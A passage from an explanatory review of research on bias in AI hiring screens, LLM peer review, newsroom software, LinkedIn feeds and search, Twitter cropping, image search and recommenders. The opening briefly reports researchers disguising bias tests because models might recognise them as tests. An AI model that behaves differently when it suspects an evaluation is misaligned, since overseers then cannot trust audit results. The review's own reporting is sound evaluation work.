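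The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four candidates applications of different quality, and made sure each racial group had strong and weak applications equally often. When the models described the requests in their own words, they now called only 2% of them bias tests. When they chose from a list of answers, they labelled 70% of the requests bias tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of similar requests with no racial contrast. Offering "bias test" as an option evidently prompted many of these answers.

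The disguised rankings also showed no significant preference for any group. This is better evidence of fairness than a tie between identical files, because the models never ranked all the candidates equally, even though the instructions allowed ties. Their output also seldom identified the request as a test without prompting. However, this evidence depends on what the models wrote about the requests, which may not reveal everything that influenced their decisions.

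### Can the models judge applicants at all?

A model that gives every applicant the same mark passes any test for bias but is useless for hiring. Kevin Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2025 audit of 13 model versions on eight consumer platforms. Webster removed the names from three résumés, one each for finance, human resources and fraud prevention, and had the models rate each résumé for all three jobs.

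ChatGPT's fast version distinguished well between the candidates. For the human resources job, it gave the matching candidate 83 and the other two 61 and 24. Grok's fast version gave them 92, 92 and 89. Grok's version had appeared unbiased in an earlier part of the audit, but it apparently made little distinction between candidates.

Webster then wrote two résumés for restaurant and café workers applying for a finance director job, and filled one with financial jargon in nonsensical contexts, such as overhearing customers discuss working capital. ChatGPT's fast version gave both very low scores and described the one with jargon as a "clever and humorous attempt" at satire. The jargon accounted for almost all the variation in scores from Grok's fast version.

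This audit used only three résumés in its main test and free versions of the models from mid-2025, so it can't show how well today's models assess applicants. Roy and colleagues tested newer models more thoroughly. They wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India, then removed up to three required qualifications. When they removed all three, one model's average score out of 100 fell for 13 of the 14 jobs, and the other models' average scores fell for all 14.

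Yes-or-no decisions were much less responsive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlisted the weakened candidate less often for 12 of the 14 jobs, but Nemotron-3-Ultra did so for only two. MiniMax-M3 cut a software engineer's average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. An audit based on yes-or-no answers could therefore miss a bias, because a name is unlikely to change a decision that stays the same when the candidate loses three required qualifications.

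Roy and colleagues compared the scores four models gave to résumés with names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian men and women. They found 29 significant differences between groups in Nemotron-3-Ultra and none in the other three models. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Nemotron's yes-or-no answers barely changed even with applicants' qualifications, so an audit that collected only those answers might well have cleared the model. An employer who used only those answers would also see less of the bias, but would have a poor screening tool.

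The researchers also tested surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the country's constitution protects, and found no significant difference from other surnames. But a model with no average preference can still give very different scores to résumés that differ only in name. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is associated with a protected group, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy, whose surname is not. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards, and others went the opposite way, so they are not evidence of bias against a caste.

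## Do AI reviewers and editors treat authors and subjects equally?

When language models review scholarly papers, the author's university usually affects the verdict more than the author's gender or race does. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 or early 2025, and most of the measured effects are small. But the use of AI in this work is growing quickly. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) reports that Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley are testing it for screening manuscripts. According to *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), leading economics journals adopted the AI tool Refine.ink in 2026 to check papers before publication.

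### How human reviewers treat authors

Journals either show reviewers the authors' names (single-blind review) or hide them (double-blind review), and comparing the two shows how much an author's identity matters. The journal Functional Ecology ran a randomised comparison from 2019 to 2022. It randomly chose half of its 3,739 submissions to carry the authors' details, and sent 1,432 submissions in total to reviewers.

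*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* reports a trial in which authors from richer and English-speaking countries got higher ratings and more invitations to revise when reviewers could see who they were, but the groups did about equally well when identities were hidden. Hiding identities did not change the gap between men and women. Women's papers did as well as men's, or slightly better, in both conditions, according to *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023). The trial probably understates the effect of identity, because about 60% of reviewers said they knew or suspected who the hidden authors were, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right.

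*Peer review and gender bias* (Squazzoni, Bravo and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of gender in peer review, covering 145 journals, about 1.7 million authors and 740,000 referees. It found that referees and editors treated women's manuscripts, if anything, more favourably than men's. The study did not measure the manuscripts' quality, so women may have submitted stronger papers and received less credit than they deserved.

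Some other studies find the opposite. In *Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals*, Fox and Paine (2019) examined more than 23,000 manuscripts in ecology and evolution. Papers with a woman as first author got slightly lower scores and more rejections after review, partly, it seems, because women and men tended to have different roles as authors. In *The present and future of peer review*, Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) conclude that such biases depend heavily on context. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found no bias in human decisions about borderline papers at one venue, but its gender results are exploratory because the researchers inferred gender from names.

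The evidence of prestige bias is more consistent. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes an experiment at a computer science conference in which four reviewers assessed each of 500 papers, and only two of the four could see the authors' identities. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, knowing the authors' identities multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend acceptance by 1.58 for papers from top universities and by 1.63 for papers by famous authors. If reviewers would otherwise recommend accepting 25% of the papers from top universities, that increase would bring the share to about 35%. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that some researchers have questioned the experiment's design.

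Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, cite a more dramatic case in which researchers invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. The share recommending rejection was 22.6% among those who saw the laureate's name, 48.2% among those who saw no name, and 65.4% among those who saw the junior author's name.

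### Ten papers under forty names

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a correspondence audit of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They took ten papers from the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, a leading American journal, and presented each under 40 invented author names. They paired every name with Harvard, Stanford, and two much less prestigious public universities, one in the same state as each.

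The researchers first had to disguise the papers, because the model identified who had written six of the ten. They then had it act as an editor, scoring each paper and deciding whether to reject it without review, and as a reviewer, giving a score, comments and a recommendation. They repeated every combination 50 times and added a version with no author, for a total of 402,500 responses.

| Comparison | Editor's score | Reviewer's score | Reviewer's rejection rate |
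|---|---|---|---|
| Less prestigious universities against Harvard and Stanford | −1.0% | −0.6% | +0.5 points |
| Women against men | −0.2% | +0.1% (not significant) | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Black against white names | −0.2% | −0.3% | +0.5 points (not significant) |

The editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities lower in all three fields, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. For a paper that would otherwise score 80 out of 100, even the largest penalty is less than 1.5 points.

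Howell and colleagues describe the effects of gender and race as 0.3% or less on every outcome, but that is true only of the scores. The estimated effect of a Black-sounding name on the rejection rate was about as large as that of a less prestigious university, though less precise. The average rejection rate was 6.7%, and by the usual standard the experiment could reliably detect only a racial gap of about one percentage point or more. The result is weak evidence that race made no difference to rejections.

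The clearest gender effect was that a less prestigious affiliation hurt women more than men. Women tended to do slightly worse than men at the less prestigious universities and slightly better at Harvard and Stanford. After correction for multiple tests, neither gap at the reviewer stage was reliable on its own, but the difference between the two gaps was. That difference was 0.6% in the reviewer's scores and 1.6 percentage points in its recommendations to reject.

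The researchers also report that revealing an author's identity lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate, but this difference could well be chance. Only 500 of the reviewer's recommendations were for papers with no named author. Of these, 41 (8.2%) were to reject, seven or eight more than expected at the average rate.

All ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. An author's identity might matter more for a borderline paper. The audit also had no human reviews of the same papers for comparison.

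### Invented CVs

Howell and colleagues asked a model to write 8,000 CVs from only a name, a field and a university, to find out what it assumes about authors. In these CVs, 54.6% of the men had tenure (permanent employment), but only 31.1% of the women did. The national figures are 53.7% and 40.8%, so the model exaggerated a real gap.

The model gave tenure far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford than to people at less prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. The published coefficients imply that it also gave people at the less prestigious universities about 63% fewer publications. Women got about 17% fewer publications than men, and people with Black-sounding names got about 21% fewer than people with white-sounding names.

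These gaps are much larger than those in the review scores. A model can evidently associate women with weaker careers and still give their papers nearly the same scores as men's. But GPT-4.1-nano generated the CVs and a different OpenAI model reviewed the papers, so the CVs are only indirect evidence of why the reviewer favoured Harvard and Stanford.

Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training has reduced models' responses to gender and race but has not targeted university prestige. This fits the hiring experiments, in which newer models often favour women and Black-sounding names, and Facchini's finding that models favoured start-up founders from elite universities. A direct test would compare reviews by the same model before and after post-training.

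The researchers also argue that the model's preference for prestigious universities is a bias and not a sensible use of evidence, because the papers were identical and the university added no information about them. But a manuscript doesn't show how carefully its authors ran their experiments, and a reviewer might reasonably treat a university's record as a rough guide to that. Doing so would still penalise careful researchers at little-known universities for something they did not do.

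### The probabilities behind a rating

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, which had accepted half of them. They attributed each paper to an author at one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities, and compared every possible pair of ratings between the two groups.

Most comparisons were ties, but all nine models favoured highly ranked universities more often than lower-ranked ones. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.1 8B, which on accepted papers gave the higher rating to the stronger university in 2.5% of comparisons and to the weaker one in 2.0%. It was largest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on rejected papers, where the stronger university got the higher rating in 26.9% of comparisons and the weaker one in 7.6%. Gemini's output occasionally included a reason, such as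 that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

Prestige may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers gave authors names that matched the country of their university, so an author's apparent nationality or ethnicity often changed along with the affiliation. To test for gender bias, they used English names and kept the university the same. The results were mixed. GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating to a woman somewhat more often than to a man. Gemini favoured men in two of its four sets of comparisons and was almost even in the other two.

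The researchers also looked for preferences that the final ratings might hide. When a model is about to write a rating, it calculates a probability for each possible number. The "hard" rating is the number in its single most probable answer. The "soft" rating is the average of all the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a model gives the same paper these probabilities under two universities:

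| | Probability of a 6 | Probability of a 7 | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger university | 70% | 30% | 6 | 6.30 |
| Weaker university | 75% | 25% | 6 | 6.25 |

The hard ratings tie, but the soft ratings slightly favor the stronger university. This can matter in practice because many systems pick an answer at random, weighted by probability. Here, the paper would get a 7 in five more of every hundred ratings with the stronger university's name on it.

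Soft ratings were available for seven of the nine models. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B gave the stronger university a higher hard rating in 4.3% of comparisons and a higher soft rating in 68.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues read this as a sign that post-training may hide a model's preferences without removing them.

Much of that increase comes from breaking ties. The hard ratings tied in 94.2% of comparisons and the soft ratings in only 4.8%. When ratings did not tie, the stronger university won 74% of the time on hard ratings and 72% on soft ones. The soft ratings therefore show that the preference extends to many more papers, but not that it is stronger. Even a difference of 0.01 counts as a win on soft ratings. Whole-number ratings will hide small differences in any model, so the ties are not evidence that post-training concealed anything.

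Other signs of status had similar effects. Nearly all the models more often gave the higher rating to a senior researcher than to an undergraduate, and all of them favoured an author with 100 publications at top venues over one with none. *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) found that adding an unimpressive CV often lowered an abstract's score in four older models. This effect was more consistent than the benefit of an impressive CV or a famous name.

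### Famous economists

To separate the effects of fame and gender, Pataranutaporn and colleagues made 27 versions of each of 330 economics papers: 20 with different authors' names, six with different universities and one with neither. Ten of the names belonged to leading economists, five men and five women, and the other ten were random, invented names. Four models then rated the papers on a six-point scale from definite rejection to acceptance without changes.

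GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher with the name of a leading male economist than with no name. That gap was larger than the one between papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th and papers from the top 25. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also favoured famous economists, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. All four models gave higher ratings to papers from MIT and Harvard.

The three models that favoured famous economists gave the leading women a smaller advantage than the leading men. Random women's names received no penalty, which suggests the models were not simply marking women down. The leading men may have been better known than the leading women, a possibility the experiment can't rule out because it used real people. The experiment did not test race.

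### A null result and some newer models

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation when two open-weight models reviewed 165 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. Qwen2.5-VL's average scores were 7.44 out of 10 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an obscure one, and Pixtral-Large's were 7.13 and 7.08.

These gaps, about 0.8% and 0.7%, are close to those Howell and colleagues found and in the same direction. The two studies may therefore differ mainly on whether such a small gap is distinguishable from chance. Alharbi's obscure institutions were also fictitious, so the models could not have learned anything about their reputations.

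The two models were also poor reviewers. Given only the text, they gave papers that humans had clearly rejected or clearly accepted nearly the same average scores, between 7.0 and 7.2, while the human averages were 3.4 for the rejected papers and 6.8 for the accepted ones. They detected only 12.1% of the errors Alharbi had planted. The null result is therefore weak evidence of fairness, as it is for hiring models that barely distinguish between applicants.

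Evidence about current models is limited. In October 2026, Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. With "Chen" in the filename instead of "Sergey", the average score was about 0.05 points lower for Claude and Gemini and practically unchanged for GPT.

For individual documents, the gaps were larger and went both ways. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher under the name "Chen", but a popular book extract 0.35 points lower. Popov repeated each combination 152 times, so random variation in the models' answers can't easily explain such gaps. But he used only one name of each kind, so the gaps may not reflect ethnicity. He also tested writing quality, so a full peer review might produce different results.

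A paper's writing style can also act as a proxy for its author's nationality, even if the journal hides the author's name. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that changing a paper's language could alter an AI review even when the research stayed the same. Human reviewers have a similar weakness. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same scientific content got lower ratings when its English sounded non-native.

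Apart from a few of Popov's documents, all these experiments used scholarly or educational writing. They are a poor guide to how AI would treat fiction or journalism submitted to book publishers and magazines, where editors look for different qualities.

### Newsrooms

In news, bias can affect the people in a story as well as its author. In June 2020, Microsoft's news site MSN republished an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism, but the site's software illustrated the article with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, the other mixed-race member of her band, Little Mix. Microsoft had recently decided to replace many of the site's human editors with software.

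The mistake looked like a failure to tell two mixed-race women apart, but Microsoft said the software had been testing a feature that chose another picture from the original article. If so, the software may not have compared the women's faces. Human editors also mix up people of the same race, and we can't tell from one error whether software does so more often.

Researchers can also use AI to measure whom a newsroom shows. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias*, built software that estimates the race of people in photographs. They ran it and an existing gender classifier on about 123,000 images from New York Times and Fox News coverage of food, travel, sport and arts between 2012 and 2022. Both outlets generally underrepresented women and racial minorities, and showed them less prominently when they did appear. The New York Times generally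 showed minorities more often than Fox did, except for Black people in sports images.

These results describe how the two outlets portrayed people, mostly before generative AI tools were widely available, so they could serve as a human baseline for AI-edited news. But the measuring software makes errors, and on test photographs it identified race correctly 75% of the time. It correctly classified 88% of Black people but only 62% of Latino people, and it mislabelled about 8% of non-Latino people as Latino.

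Such errors can badly distort the count for a small group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people pictured are Latino. At the test error rates, the software would correctly identify 31 of them and wrongly add about 77 others, for a total of 108. A newsroom that relied on this count would believe it had shown Latino people more than twice as often as it had.

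## Do feeds, search and recommendations show some groups less?

The evidence on feeds is weaker than the evidence on images because outsiders can't see how often a social network shows each member's posts, while anyone can count the people in a newspaper's photographs. Image search underrepresents women in many occupations, and a recent audit found too few women near the top of LinkedIn's search results for recruiters. It is still unknown whether LinkedIn's feed gives posts less reach because a woman wrote them, although that claim has attracted far more attention than these findings.

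### Women who posted as men

In 2025 the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans asked two men to publish the same post on LinkedIn at the same time as they did. Rosseinsky reports in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn* that the men's posts did better, even though the women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400. Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, while each man's post got several thousand views.

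That autumn, other women changed their own profiles to look male and published the results. The table combines figures from Rosseinsky, Telford and Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*

| User | What she changed | Reported change in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, and the wording of her profile and posts | Four or five times as high (reports differ) |
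| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Up 818% on the previous seven days |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | Up 220% |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | More than doubled |
| Nicole Ratcliffe | Name, photo and gender setting, for 48 hours | Up (no figure) |
| Cass Cooper | Gender, and in one account race | Down |

Cooper, a Black writer, suspected that the white women's results would not hold for everyone. According to Telford, Cooper's reach fell drastically when she made her profile look like a white man's, and fell further when she posted as a Black man. Hinchliffe and Rosseinsky mention only the switch to a Black man. If Telford's version is right, Cooper's result contradicts the simple theory that LinkedIn favours white men. Telford also reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found men and women who had switched and seen no meaningful change.

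### Why the results do not isolate gender

Cornish changed several things at once. She had ChatGPT make her profile more "male coded", and it replaced terms such as "clinician advocate" with language about "driving ethical growth". She also had AI rewrite old posts that had done badly. Her result could have come from her apparent gender, from the new wording, or from a topic that interested more people that week.

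Others kept their wording the same, but their timing is a problem. Cornish, Gallop and Ratcliffe had all become concerned because their reach had dropped. When a fluctuating number is unusually low, it will often rise afterwards whatever people do, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

The people who published their results were also unlikely to be typical. Suppose 2,000 women switch, switching has no effect, and in any given week 2% of users see their reach triple by chance. About 40 of the women will then see their reach triple right after switching, and they have more reason to post about it than the others. Ayling called her test "in no way scientific", though she thought the pattern deserved investigation.

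The paired posts by Gallop, Evans and the two men avoid some of these problems because the text and the time were the same. But identical posts often get unequal exposure for other reasons. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, took repeated snapshots of the top 50 posts in 1,366 feeds on Bluesky, a social network whose users can build and publish their own feeds. They found 64,853 cases in which different authors had published identical text within two hours of each other. In 33% of these cases, one copy was in the top 50 and another was not.

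An author's history on the feed predicted much of the difference. When a feed had shown one author before but not the other, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when the newcomer had more followers, their copy ranked lower 74% of the time. Wang and Singhal did not test gender, but their results show that posts with the same words, even two hundred of them, can differ in reach for reasons unrelated to gender.

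Taylor and Ayling changed only the gender setting, keeping the same name and photo. Social Media Today points out that this makes readers' prejudice an unlikely explanation for the rises. Either LinkedIn's software responded to the setting, which the company denies, or the rises had another cause and followed the switch by coincidence. Two reports are too few to tell which.

### LinkedIn's denial

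Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied that the company's systems "do not use demographic information" to decide how visible a post is. She said LinkedIn had tested some of the posts in question and found that neither gender nor pronouns had influenced their distribution. A spokesperson told Rosseinsky that the company also checks for gender disparities across millions of posts. The statements quoted in the press contain no figures, so outsiders can't judge how small a disparity these checks would detect.

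The denial could be true and women's posts could still get less reach, because the feed uses information that may act as a proxy for gender. LinkedIn has since described parts of its system in more detail. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026), a language model processes a summary of each post that includes the author's headline, company and industry, the post's text, and how much engagement it has had. A newer component chooses posts by people the reader doesn't follow. According to Hutchinson's *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (2026), it matches them to the reader's job title, industry, seniority and education, among other things.

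Women and men are unevenly spread across industries and senior jobs, so any of these features could carry information about gender. Cornish's new headline would also have been a direct input to a system like this, but a change to the gender setting should not have been. These descriptions date from 2026, after the experiments, but LinkedIn had said by August 2025 that it was using language models in its feed.

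Readers may also cause a gap, since a feed trained on engagement reproduces their preferences. Suppose 5% of readers respond to men's posts and 4% respond to equally good posts by women, and prejudice is the only reason for the difference. A feed that predicts these rates accurately will rank the men's posts higher.

Under LinkedIn's published approach to fairness, this is not necessarily a fault. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) separates equal treatment by the AI from wider expectations of an equitable product. Under its framework, the AI treats groups equally if its scores are equally accurate for each group, so that a predicted 4% means 4% whoever wrote the post. The feed in this example passes that test. The paper acknowledges that this standard can preserve the status quo. The test in Jain's statement, whether the system ranks one group systematically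 lower than another, sounds stricter, but it is unclear how LinkedIn now defines "systematically".

### A test that could isolate gender

As of December 2026, no one outside LinkedIn appears to have published a controlled test of whether an author's gender affects how widely its feed shows their posts. Such a test would need many volunteers, and a computer would have to choose at random who changes the gender on their profile and when, so that no one makes the change in response to a run of bad weeks. The volunteers would write their posts in advance and leave their headlines and job descriptions unchanged, and the computer would assign the posts to dates at random.

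The researchers would also need to vary the gender setting, the visible name and photo, and the wording separately, because each would point to a different cause.

| What volunteers change | What a gap in reach would suggest |
|---|---|
| Gender setting only | The ranking system uses the setting |
| Name and photo only | Readers respond to gender, or the system infers it |
| Wording only | Readers or the system prefer a certain style |

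Researchers could separate the two explanations in the second row by comparing clicks per view. If readers respond equally often to men and women but the system shows women's posts to fewer people, the ranking is the more likely cause. If readers respond to women less often from the start, the readers are at least partly responsible. LinkedIn could settle the question more directly by scoring the same post under a man's name and a woman's name before anyone had seen it.

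Reach varies so much that a small trial would be almost useless. Suppose each volunteer publishes ten posts as a woman and ten as a man, and the researchers compare the average logarithm of reach, which stops one viral post from dominating. Assume that by chance these differences vary between volunteers with a standard deviation of 0.5. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is then:

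2.8 × 0.5 ÷ √(number of volunteers)

With 20 volunteers this is 0.31, or a 37% difference in reach. With 200 it is 0.10, or about 10%. A trial of that size would easily detect an effect like those Ferguson and Taylor reported, and could rule one out.

The calculation counts volunteers, not posts, because posts by the same person tend to do similarly well. For example, in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), pooling hourly view counts of videos about Israel and Palestine gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶ for the difference in reach between the two sides, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. Comparing accounts instead gave a p-value of 0.81, and the gap nearly vanished.

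A volunteer's earlier reach could also affect later results, as it seems to on Bluesky, so some volunteers should keep one identity throughout. LinkedIn's rules on false profiles might be another obstacle. Using LinkedIn's own logs would avoid both problems, and the company has given outsiders limited access before. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes auditors in the US and UK who ran queries on 70 million feed ranking events without receiving the raw data. Their software added random noise to the answers to protect individuals. The auditors compared industries, but the same arrangement could be used to compare men and women.

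### The top of a recruiter's search

LinkedIn also sells a search tool that ranks members for recruiters, and researchers have audited it without the company's help. For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues used a basic recruiter subscription to collect data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025. They inferred each candidate's gender from the first name, and the results matched their own reading of profiles and photos 95% of the time.

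The main analysis used searches narrow enough for the researchers to see the whole list of candidates. They could then compare women's share of the top places with women's share of everyone LinkedIn had found for that search. One of their measures was:

skew = ln(share of the top places ÷ share of all candidates found)

If women are 40% of the candidates but hold 8 of the top 25 places, their share of those places is 32% and the skew is ln(0.32/0.40), or −0.22. A skew of zero means the two shares are equal.

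In nearly every search, women were underrepresented among the first 25 candidates. The gap mostly disappeared by about the 75th to 100th place, but recruiters may not read that far. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of the top 25 and top 50.

In 2019 LinkedIn described a method it had used to try to prevent this, which fills each place with the best-scoring candidate from whichever gender is furthest below its share so far. LinkedIn reported that the method improved the average skew of the worse-off group in the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 23% below its share to 1% below. Behzad and colleagues found significantly larger shortfalls at the end of each of the first four pages, even after allowing for variation between searches and days.

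Those shortfalls are hard to reconcile with the 2019 method, which should keep women within one place of their share at every point in the list. LinkedIn may have changed the system, or may assign gender differently from the researchers. The researchers read the narrowing gap further down the list as a sign that LinkedIn still uses some such method. I put less weight on that because some of the searches found fewer than 200 people, and women's share of the top results must approach their share of all results as more of the list is counted.

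The researchers could not determine why women ranked lower because they could not see LinkedIn's scores. Each score combines estimates of how qualified a candidate is and how likely they are to answer a recruiter, and a lower estimate of either could move women down the ranking.

### Which face stays in the picture

A system can also determine which part of a single post people see. Twitter used to crop large photos automatically to fit its feed. A model trained on eye-tracking data predicted which point in a photo would draw the most attention, and the software centred the preview there.

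In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's image previews seemed to favour white faces. They tested this with tall images that had a white person at one end and a Black person at the other. In the best-known example, the preview showed Mitch McConnell and left out Barack Obama. Twitter replied that its tests before release had found no racial or gender bias, but said it would look again.

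Three Twitter researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), published tests of the company's cropping model in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They randomly paired photos of celebrities from different groups, joined each pair into one image and recorded which person the model chose. An unbiased model would choose each group half the time. The model departed from an even split by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white over Black people. The racial gap was larger among women (7%) than among men (2%).

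The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but it was much weaker than the viral examples suggested. People had shared the most striking crops, just as LinkedIn users later shared the most striking rises in reach. In Twitter's case, the company's researchers then ran a controlled test and published the numbers.

The researchers also examined complaints that the software cropped photos of women to show their bodies. In each group, only about three in every 100 photos were cropped around something other than the head, often a detail such as the number on a sports shirt.

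Part of the problem was that the software used only the highest-scoring point, which exaggerated slight biases in the model, much as ranking does in a feed. In May 2021, Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped. The researchers had recommended giving the choice back to users, partly because even with equal rates, the software could still portray someone in a way they disliked.

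### Who appears in image search

Image search influences what people think a typical doctor or engineer looks like. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for the gender-neutral word "person" in the local languages of dozens of countries. The results showed a larger share of men in countries with greater gender inequality.

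They then tested whether such results affect people. Nearly 400 Americans saw sets of images for obscure occupations, such as peruker (a wigmaker). Some sets were about 90% men, as in search results from very unequal countries, and others were about half women. Before seeing the images, participants tended to assume these workers were men. The balanced sets weakened that assumption and led participants to choose more evenly between men and women when picking someone to hire. The male-dominated sets had neither effect.

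A larger study, *Online images amplify gender bias* by Guilbeault, Delecourt, Hull and colleagues (2024), examined more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, covering 3,495 occupations and social roles. Women were more underrepresented in the images than in online text, public opinion or US census figures. The census comparison shows that the images do more than reflect who does each job.

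In an experiment with 450 people, some searched Google for images of occupations and others for written descriptions. Those who looked at images had stronger gender stereotypes afterward, and the researchers could still detect a difference three days later. Written descriptions can leave out gender, which photos almost always suggest.

The 2025 study that found ChatGPT made women younger than men in the résumés it generated also analyzed nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In these, women looked younger than men across the same occupations and roles, especially in high-status and well-paid work. In an experiment with 459 people, searching for images of occupations strengthened participants' tendency to associate women with youth and affected the ages they preferred when hiring.

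These experiments are good evidence that skewed images influence beliefs, at least briefly, but weaker evidence that the ranking adds to the skew. If photographers and websites publish more pictures of male engineers, even a search engine that picked pictures at random would return mostly men. To isolate the ranking's effect, researchers would have to compare the top results with all the relevant images in the search engine's index, much as Behzad and colleagues compared the top 25 candidates with the full list.

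### What viewers see on YouTube

Feeds can also show different things to men and women. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* used 160 automated accounts that did not state a gender. Half were "male-coded" and mostly watched videos about cars, sport and gaming. The other half were "female-coded" and mostly watched how-to, style and personal videos. A fifth of each group's clicks went to news and politics.

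Over the last 50 of 150 steps, political videos made up 17.2% of recommendations to female-coded accounts and 13.4% to male-coded accounts. Law and crime accounted for 17.8% of the political videos that male-coded accounts saw and 9.4% of those that female-coded accounts saw. That gap would remain statistically significant after correction for testing about 20 issues, but the gap in defence videos (24.5% against 17.3%) would not. Male-coded accounts also got a smaller share of politically neutral content (63.3% against 70.9%).

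The study varied interests rather than gender, though it calls the result gender bias. A woman who watches car videos would presumably get the "male" recommendations. The results show that a person's hobbies affect which political content YouTube recommends, so men and women may see different news on average. They do not show that YouTube responds to gender itself, or that it gives women who make videos a smaller audience.

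### How exposure feeds on itself

The YouTube accounts also give a view of how recommendations build on earlier ones. The clicks of accounts with similar recommendations predicted what an account would see next about as well as its own clicks did. A viewer's feed therefore depends partly on what other people have already clicked. When a system learns from such clicks, it can create a feedback loop:

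1. The system shows some people's work more than others'.
2. Users click on some of what they see. They cannot click on work that the system never shows them.
3. The developer retrains the system on those clicks.
4. The new version gives more exposure to whatever attracted clicks, and the cycle starts again.

How much the feedback loop widens a gap depends on how the system uses clicks. In an invented example, men and women publish equally good posts. The table shows the men's share of views after ten rounds of retraining.

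| How the system divides the next round's views | Men start with 60% of views, and users click equally often | Both start with 50%, and users click men's posts 10% more often |
|---|---|---|
| By total clicks | 60% | 72% |
| By clicks per view | 50% | 52% |

A system that ranks posts by total clicks preserves a head start forever, because posts with more views collect more clicks. It also amplifies a slight preference among users over time. Ranking by clicks per view removes the head start at once and stops the amplification, but the users' preference remains. The ranking then adds almost nothing to the bias, and changing it to ignore users' preferences would be a different kind of decision from fixing a fault.

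Real feeds are more complicated, but popularity often affects what they show. LinkedIn's engineers found that their language model was not using posts' view counts because it processed the numbers as meaningless text. According to PPC Land, they converted the counts into percentiles the model could use, and the recommendations became more relevant by the company's measure. The same change could help posts that already have an audience. The advantage of established authors on Bluesky also fits this pattern, but Wang and Singhal could not see how most of the feeds worked, and some may instead favour authors whom the feeds' creators trust.

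Researchers have studied the feedback loop and gender together in music recommendation. For *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) trained a common type of recommender on the listening histories of some 330,000 people. About a quarter of the artists in those histories were women. On average, the first woman appeared in seventh or eighth place in the recommendations, compared with about fourth if artists had been picked at random. When the researchers simulated repeated rounds of listening and retraining, moving men a few places down the list gradually made listening more balanced. The simulation assumed that people play what the system recommends, so it cannot show how real listeners would react.

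*Artist gender representation in music streaming* (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, 2020) compared songs that a major streaming service recommended with songs that listeners chose for themselves. Women's share was low in both, but slightly higher among the recommendations. The recommender was therefore not the main reason that people heard few women on that service, though years of radio, charts and earlier recommendations may have influenced listeners' own choices.

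## What does the law require, and has it worked?

Hiring software faces more specific legal rules than feeds or editorial software do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms, but Gaebler and colleagues describe these as checks on whether a platform complies with the act, a much broader question than bias.

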